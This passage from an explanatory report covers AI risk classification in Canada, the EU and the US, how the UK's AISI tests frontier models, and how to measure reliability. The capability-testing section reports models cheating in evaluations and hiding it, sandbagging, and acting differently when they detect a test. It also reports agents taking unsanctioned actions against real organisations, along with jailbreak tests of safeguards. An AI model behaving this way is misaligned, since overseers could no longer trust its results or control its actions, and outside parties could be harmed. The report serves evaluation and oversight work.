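| System | 9 | 17 | 9 | A vendor built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 | Trade secret, hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 | A wrong flag could hold up rent money for months |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 | Personal information from several sources |
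| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 94 | |

If the department also gets 63 of the 77 mitigation points (81.8%), it qualifies for the 15% deduction. The current score is then 94 × 0.85 = 79.9, or 47.3% of 169, which puts the system at Level II.

Departments complete the assessment again before launch, and one changed answer can alter the result. During design, the department answered yes to whether it would consult groups outside government, with claimants' representatives in mind. Before launch, the question is whether it has consulted anyone. The project ran late and the meetings never took place, so the answer becomes no. If that lowers the mitigation score by two points, to 61 of 77 (79.2%), the deduction no longer applies. The current score is then the full 94, or 55.6%, which puts the system at Level III.

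The rules on final decisions and peer review change nothing here, because an officer already makes the final decision and one peer reviewer is still enough. But staff now have to take training courses, the department has to publish more about how the system works, and the deputy head has to approve the system.

Oddly, two points of mitigation can move the final score by 14. Any raw score from 87 to 99 falls in Level III without the deduction and in Level II with it. A department with 62 mitigation points can't lower its score further by earning the other 15, and a department with 40 gets no deduction for improving unless it reaches 62. A sliding deduction would avoid this, but it would also let departments reach a lower level through many small measures that do little for claimants.

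The way the form handles unknown answers is a worse problem. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to select the option with the lowest score, which lowers the total on a risk question. A department that has never looked into how long a wrongly stopped benefit affects a family could therefore end up at a lower level than one that looked and found that the effects last for years. For a few questions, such as whether the training data represents the clients, the form offers "unsure" and requires an explanation, which is better because a reviewer can see what the department doesn't know.

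### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act uses categories instead of a score, and a system is high-risk if it falls under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I covers AI in products that already have European safety rules, such as medical devices, if the AI is a safety component or the product itself and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The list includes evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits, so the housing-benefit program would probably be high-risk.

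The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) enacted it in July, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

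- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply

Other systems that reach the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a company can keep selling an unchanged system for years. A welfare office that starts using the housing-benefit program in November 2027 would normally have until August 2030 to comply. Families whose claims it flags in the meantime would not have the Act's high-risk protections.

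Lists are easier to apply than scores, but they set sharp cutoffs. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares a file for a human to assess. The claims-ranking system would probably not qualify, although its vendor might argue that ranking is only preparation. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, and predicting errors from a claimant's personal data looks like profiling. A vendor would have a much stronger case for a program that only checks whether a form is complete.

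The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the provider determines that purpose. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever purpose the provider stated.

The European Commission was supposed to explain the classification rules by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May as a consultation draft with practical examples.

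### High-impact uses in the US government

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

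Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis". In the housing-benefit case, the agency could say that the officer's own check is the basis for the decision and the ranking only determines whose file the officer opens. Canada's directive doesn't allow that argument. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on critical federal benefits, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing or waive individual requirements. De Mooy cites OMB's practice of tracking such waivers as a model for the secretive frontier framework, which is fair, since a recorded waiver at least shows outsiders where to look.

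Agencies had some practice at this before the memorandum. The consolidated federal inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. Agencies had marked 227 of them, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety under the previous administration's broader definition. That count depends entirely on the agencies' own labels, and it does not show how many uses agencies now call high-impact or whether they met the April 2026 deadline.

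### Who checks the classification

In all three systems, the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI classifies it first. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else knows the AI well enough at that stage, but the organisation saves time and money if it rates the AI "low risk".

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments have to produce evidence on request. In the Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, people consulted about the directive asked for stronger oversight, a public register of systems, and assessments that were better and easier to find. The government has since required departments to approve their assessments as well as complete them. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*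 (2024) also proposed that peer reviewers examine the assessment along with the system.

That would help with a system that belongs at Level IV but was rated Level II, but not with one wrongly rated Level I. Level I systems have no peer review, so outside experts are least likely to see the worst errors.

Publishing an assessment partly substitutes for outside review, because anyone can read the answers and disagree with them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, under an older version of the scoring. That made the tool Level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants. The department described the tool as "content generation", a category that does include triage, although "process optimization and workflow automation" sounds closer. The choice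 may be reasonable and may not have affected the level, but readers can question it, which they couldn't do if the department had never completed the assessment.

In the EU, a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in a public database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, and Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that they can penalise misclassification. The July regulation removed two items from the database entry, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Journalists and claimants' groups will still be able to see that a company has exempted itself and on which condition, but not its explanation. The classification rules don't apply yet, so there is no enforcement record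 to show how often providers misclassify systems.

The best evidence on inventories comes from US federal audits that predate M-25-21. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five had given complete information about every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. A few months later the same office found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory wasn't AI. Checking the entries in an inventory is a weak way to find systems missing from it. To find those, an auditor has to use other sources, such as purchase records, software licences or complaints from the public.

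A reviewer can also check the classifications directly by rescoring a random sample of systems whose owners rated them low-risk. If 5 out of 50 were in the wrong tier, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. That estimate is imprecise, but rescoring 50 questionnaires takes far less work than doing 50 full reviews, and it covers systems that would otherwise get no outside check.

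## Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities

Government testers begin a full review of a frontier model with the worst things it might do or help someone else do. The British and American safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Britain's AISI lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations from later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI described its own procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. The tests have become much harder since then, but the steps are roughly the same.

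### Choosing a threat

AISI prioritizes threats that could do the most damage and those where government knows things that companies don't. It tests whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. It also looks for abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself onto other computers.

"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test, so testers first need a risk model, which is a specific path from something the AI can do to a real harm. The path depends on who is using the AI. A trained virologist might want help with one obscure step, while a novice needs help with nearly everything and may not know what to ask. When the concern is novices, AISI wants the test prompts to sound like theirs, for instance by taking them from recorded conversations. Information about real plots and plotters is often secret, which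 is one reason for a state body to do this work.

In 2024, AISI hoped to eventually define in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold. By December 2025, AISI's chemical and biological work included assessing models against the developers' own thresholds, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is practical, but it means AISI is partly checking models against requirements that the companies wrote.

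### Turning the threat into tasks

Testers can't let a model help with a real attack, so they give it safer tasks that need similar skills. The examples below come from the *Trends Report* and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Kind of test | The task | Published result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
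| Question set | Answer over 280 open-ended biology questions | The best models beat PhD-level experts by about 60% | Practical laboratory skill |
| Capture the flag | Find a string of text hidden in a target computer system | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level | Combining skills in a long attack |
| Cyber range | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps | Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Defenders who respond |
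| Self-replication | Do simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power | The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 | Doing every step in sequence, undetected |
| Uplift study | Write a laboratory procedure, with or without AI | Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one | Carrying out the procedure |

Two of these numbers are easy to misread. The biologists averaged 38% on the questions, so a model that beat them by 60% scored about 61%. In the uplift study, the AI group had 4.7 times the odds of success of the group with only the internet, which is less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean 54% of the AI group had succeeded.

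Uplift studies come closest to answering the most important question, whether the model makes people more dangerous than they already were, but they are slow and expensive. AISI found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not by itself show that consulting the model more improved their chances, since keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

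Because the time before a launch is short, AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work and may then bring in experts for several weeks. This saves a lot of effort on unremarkable models. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability, nobody does the deeper tests that might have found it. AISI listed this as an open problem.

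AISI also writes and reviews its methods, and even drafts of its report, before it gets the model. This leaves more of the short testing period for testing and makes it harder for testers to decide what a test was supposed to measure after seeing a disappointing or alarming score.

### Setting a baseline

A model's score of 61% is alarming if experts score 38%, but much less so if they score 95%. The experts' scores depend on test conditions that headline results seldom include, such as whether they could use the internet, how long they had and whether they had any reason to try hard. When experts don't try hard, their lower scores make the model look better by comparison.

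AISI measures the length of its shorter cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

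An older model can also serve as the baseline, which is cheaper and shows change well. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the cyber horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would increase it nearly sixfold in a year. But finding that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one is reassuring only if the older one was safe.

Comparisons are especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has between first seeing a capability in a closed model and that capability becoming freely available.

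The American centre, then called CAISI, also published this kind of work. NIST, the American standards agency that houses it, lists evaluations of several leading DeepSeek models, including one of V4 Pro in April 2026. In July the centre and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

### Getting the model to do its best

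A model's first answer is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it, so testers try to draw out more of what the model can do. This is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Testers should develop these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another. Otherwise they may tailor the methods to the test and overstate what the model can do.

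AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and its score on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach the same 25% success rate. In 2025, institutes from several countries tested agents together, mainly to study the testing method, because earlier exercises had shown that, as AISI put it, "small methodological changes can have a large impact".

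Letting a model work for longer is often the easiest way to improve its results. Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, which also limits the computing power it uses while working, known as test-time compute. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, found that models were failing tasks they could have completed with higher caps. AISI then tested models with a range of token budgets on hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

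AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. Two months earlier, AISI had said that its longest task took 12 hours and that, without the lower cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Still, a higher cap can apparently let a model do a day's work that it seemed unable to do under a lower one.

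Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number required grows with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. It also hides more of what newer models can do than of what older ones can, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

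More computing power doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. Gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

The latest published result shows how much a token cap can matter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that its fastest run cost about $50. At the same price per token, that is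 about 22 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap AISI uses to compare models over time, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed all 12 runs.

AISI has good reason to keep the low cap for tracking trends, since changing it would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Someone deciding on a release needs the high-budget result, because few serious attackers would stop at $6 worth of tokens. AISI now tests the strongest models at several budgets and tries to find the point where extra spending stops raising the score. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do.

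### Testing the safeguards separately

The tests so far measure what a model can do with its safeguards weakened or switched off. A separate team then simulates attacks on the version meant for customers.

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long skilled attackers need to defeat them. The *Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the first model and just over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. Up to then, AISI had found such a jailbreak in every system it tested. Testers reportedly found none in Fable 5, which would make it an exception.

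The 40-fold improvement covers only two models and one heavily defended subject. AISI found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful request through, and some recent models had weak protection even in biology. Once somebody has published a method that works, the hours experts spent breaking a model are a poor guide to how long the next attacker will need, but they do show whether the developer has made an effort. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, which suggests that developers have to build good safeguards on purpose.

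### Reporting to the developer

The institute gives its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to fix a safeguard and test it again. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

AISI wants to talk to the developer's own testers and see their results, so that it can check whether it is getting similar performance from the model. It is more guarded about its own tests, and asks for guarantees that the developer will not log them, because a company that knew the questions could train its next model on the answers, even by accident.

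By the time the report arrives, the developer may have changed the model. AISI's published April tests of Mythos Preview used an early version, which finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the early version had never finished. A report should therefore name the exact version tested, and readers should check whether that version is the one on sale.

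### What a capability result says about risk

Zero Energy is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out a difficult cyberattack by itself. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

The result is weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' systems. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real attacker would first have to gain that access.

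Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result could therefore matter much more to a council running old software than to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

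A model with dangerous capabilities can launch without causing a disaster, because developers usually release such models with filters and criminals need time to work out how to use a new tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence that the capability is harmless. To estimate the risk, a reviewer has to combine the capability result with the safeguard result, and consider who would want to misuse the model and how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

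### Failing to find a capability

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, at least under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the budget may have been too small, the scaffold poorly designed or the task broken, or the model may have refused to try.

A test can also miss a capability by chance. If a model completes an attack one time in ten, ten independent attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and the report will then show no successes. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts should expect about a hundred successes.

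Mythos Preview initially failed on Cooling Tower, a range AISI had built to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. AISI rightly warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version succeeded on the range within weeks.

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model did at each step, helps to separate these causes. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them for refusals, faulty tools and characteristic mistakes. AISI notes elsewhere that a pass rate alone can't show whether a bug hindered the model or whether the model could have solved more tasks with better engineering.

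A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough that an automated check misses it. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that models were sandbagging unprompted and found none, although it acknowledged its methods could have missed some.

Negative results can still be very informative. A model probably can't complete a whole attack if it repeatedly fails an easy early step despite good tools and a large budget, and its score has stopped rising. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument depends on how well testers elicited the model's capabilities, and they need to redo it when someone finds a better way to use the model.

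### Models that break the rules or recognise the test

A success can also mislead if the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimums, because AISI's automated monitor may miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training affects cheating more than ability does.

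Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not much use. The models did not reliably disclose cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review takes time that testers may not have before a launch.

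Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of its programming tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of cases in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

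A likely reason is that they guessed wrong about what the test was for. Models that worked out the true purpose succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its scores didn't accurately predict how well they would behave.

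Testers are also becoming less able to see how models work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on its pre-deployment tests and finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring often relies on a model's written reasoning, so finding nothing suspicious there is less reassuring than it was before.

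OpenAI responds by combining several kinds of evidence. It uses fixed tests to compare models, observes them in training and real use, and uses other AI agents to search for bad behaviour. It also tries to make tests more realistic with each generation, since a newer model may recognise that a scenario is a test when an older one did not.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. AISI found no resulting harm, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

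AISI has also started to test for the behaviour itself. In simulations it reported in September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The new precautions may make a model look weaker than it is, since real attackers have internet access and the model is tested without it. Both Astra models still solved Zero Energy when AISI ran it with the internet off.

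## Measuring whether a system is reliable

One success is enough to prove that a model can carry out a dangerous task, but it takes many trials to measure whether a system does its ordinary job reliably. The reviewer has to define that job before counting successes and failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites an ISO definition of reliability as the ability to do what is required without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

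Suppose a welfare office wants a language model to check whether housing-benefit claims include all the required documents. "The checker is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that, for current claimants using the current form, the checker wrongly reports a document as missing in fewer than one in 1,000 claims. The checker could meet this target and still overlook half the documents that are missing, so the office needs a separate target for overlooked documents.

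### What a run of successes proves

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Test result | What it supports, with 95% confidence | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
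| 0 failures in 300 trials | Below 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 trials | Below 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 0 failures in 30,000 trials | Below 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 2 failures in 1,000 trials | Between about 0.02% and 0.7% | About 240 to 7,200 |

A system that passes all 3,000 of its test trials could still fail 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Two failures in 1,000 trials suggest a failure rate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, a roughly 30-fold range. A vendor who quotes only the 0.2% leaves out how uncertain that estimate is, which the buyer needs to know.

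### When failures come together

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is seldom true of software. The same model reads every claim, so if it misreads one landlord's tenancy agreement, it will probably misread the rest of that landlord's agreements. A bad update can also cause thousands of failures in one morning.

Testers can make this worse by reusing a small set of cases. If they reword 100 claims in 30 ways each, they have 3,000 trials but still only 100 claims. A common formula for clustered samples divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. If all the versions of a claim succeed or fail together, the bound is 3%.

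NIST's *New Report*, which introduced NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The welfare office needs to know generalized accuracy, since it already has the answers to its test claims.

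Asking the same question several times is still useful, because it shows whether a system makes mistakes at random or always on the same inputs. Suppose two checkers each average 97% accuracy, and each checks every claim five times. One makes its mistakes at random, so it is right all five times on only about 86% of claims (0.97⁵). The other always fails on the same 3% of claims, perhaps those with handwritten agreements, and is right all five times on the other 97%.

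The Princeton researchers argue that people can target a fix at failures on an identifiable set of tasks, but not at failures that change from run to run. For a yes-or-no check, though, random errors can be easier to deal with. The office could run the first checker three times and take the majority answer, which would cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. Voting would not help the second checker, which would wrongly hold up the same claimants every time they applied. Voting also doesn't help a system that acts on its first answer, for example by sending a payment.

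NIST's researchers separate these two sources of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that can estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They illustrate it with two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with questions about whether an argument was logically valid, word problems about simple tables produced more consistent results when models repeated a question, but more variation from one question to another. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it gives testers some ways to check them.

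Princeton University reports that AI agents often cope well with technical faults, such as a service that times out, but fail when someone phrases the same request differently. Claimants and caseworkers won't all phrase requests as the testers did, so a reviewer should try several versions of each request and count them as one cluster.

The reviewer should also break the results down by subgroup. If a checker is right on only 60% of claims from self-employed people, who make up 5% of claimants, and on 99% of all other claims, its overall accuracy is still 97%. Small groups need extra test cases. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 150 from self-employed people, and even a perfect score on those would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 2%. Failure rates alone don't establish whether a difference between groups is unfair.

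### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, provides the most direct recent evidence on consistency. It tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and solved every family when allowed several attempts. But when Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did much worse. One solved nearly every family when allowed several attempts, but only 18.6% consistently.

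Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The gap between the two kinds of score is more informative, because it shows that a model can have an ability and still not use it dependably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. An office that plans to feed scanned letters into the document checker should therefore test it with scanned letters, and shouldn't assume that a higher reasoning setting will fix misreadings.

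Reliability may not be improving as fast as ability. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that, between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary and used a limited set of benchmarks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on its own test over the past six months. Neither result shows whether a given new model is more dependable than the one it replaces, so the office would have to repeat its tests after an upgrade.

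### Whether the test resembles the use

A test is valid if it measures what the reviewer wants to know. More trials reduce chance error, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. An office could test its checker on 30,000 clean PDFs and get a narrow confidence interval, yet learn very little about how the checker handles letters that claimants photograph at home.

Past claims make realistic test cases, but the office may know the right answer only for those an officer checked closely. If officers mostly checked suspicious claims, the test will contain too few ordinary ones. The office can fix this by having staff check a random sample, which is slow but gives a much better estimate of reliability.

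Singapore has tried having outside testers examine whole applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and released the results that May. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 16 specialist firms tested generative AI applications from 17 organisations. The foundation thought too much testing focused on the safety of the underlying models. An application also depends on the data, processes and other software around the model, each of which can fail, and a hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service desk.

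The pilot's main lesson was that this testing still needs a lot of human judgement. TechNode Global reports that participants found it hard to turn general risks into tests for a specific situation, and that subject experts were recommended throughout an application's life. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, similarly reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. In the welfare office, a caseworker would know which documents claimants often photograph badly, but a software tester might never think to ask about this.

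The pilot is better evidence about how to test applications than about how often they fail. Some organisations chose their own testers, and nearly all the applications were already in use, mostly with people checking the output. Testing applications already in use made realistic conditions easier to find, but those most likely to fail a pre-deployment review may never have been deployed. The foundation followed the pilot with a draft starter kit for testers. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists four risks that the kit covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The list does not include giving different answers to the same question.

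Even a realistic test goes out of date, because the office may redesign its form, the benefit rules may change, or officers may start to trust the checker and stop opening the files. A reviewer can test for some of this in advance by running the system separately on last year's and this year's forms, or by watching officers use it for a few weeks. NIST is working on this problem through its ARIA programme. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers to see how systems perform in varied real-world conditions. The system still needs monitoring after launch, because reviewers cannot test it on future forms.

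### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A model may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. To detect this, test designers can plant a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, alongside the questions. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the test. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance recommends this method. Failure to reproduce the string is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, since someone may have copied the questions without the string. Keeping the questions private is safer. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, and in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

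The answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that many developers cite. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 84%, and a score of 95% would be suspicious. The 99 were multi-step problems chosen for a particular study, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere in the exam.

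Testers increasingly use another AI model to grade open-ended answers. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders and an AI grader called Sol ranked 17 models almost identically. Thirteen models had the same rank in both lists, and the other four differed by at most two places. Another AI grader, Qwen, matched the human ranking less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.99 for Sol.

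Agreement on rankings is enough for choosing between models, but not for applying a pass mark. A grader that gave every model ten extra points would rank them correctly but could pass some that should fail. Grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose a claim-checking system gets 0.5% of claims wrong, and the grader catches two-thirds of those failures but also marks 1% of correct answers as wrong. The grader will report a failure rate of about 1.3%, and about three-quarters of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong. A person should therefore review every reported failure and a random sample of the passes to find failures the grader missed.

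### What NIST asks evaluators to report

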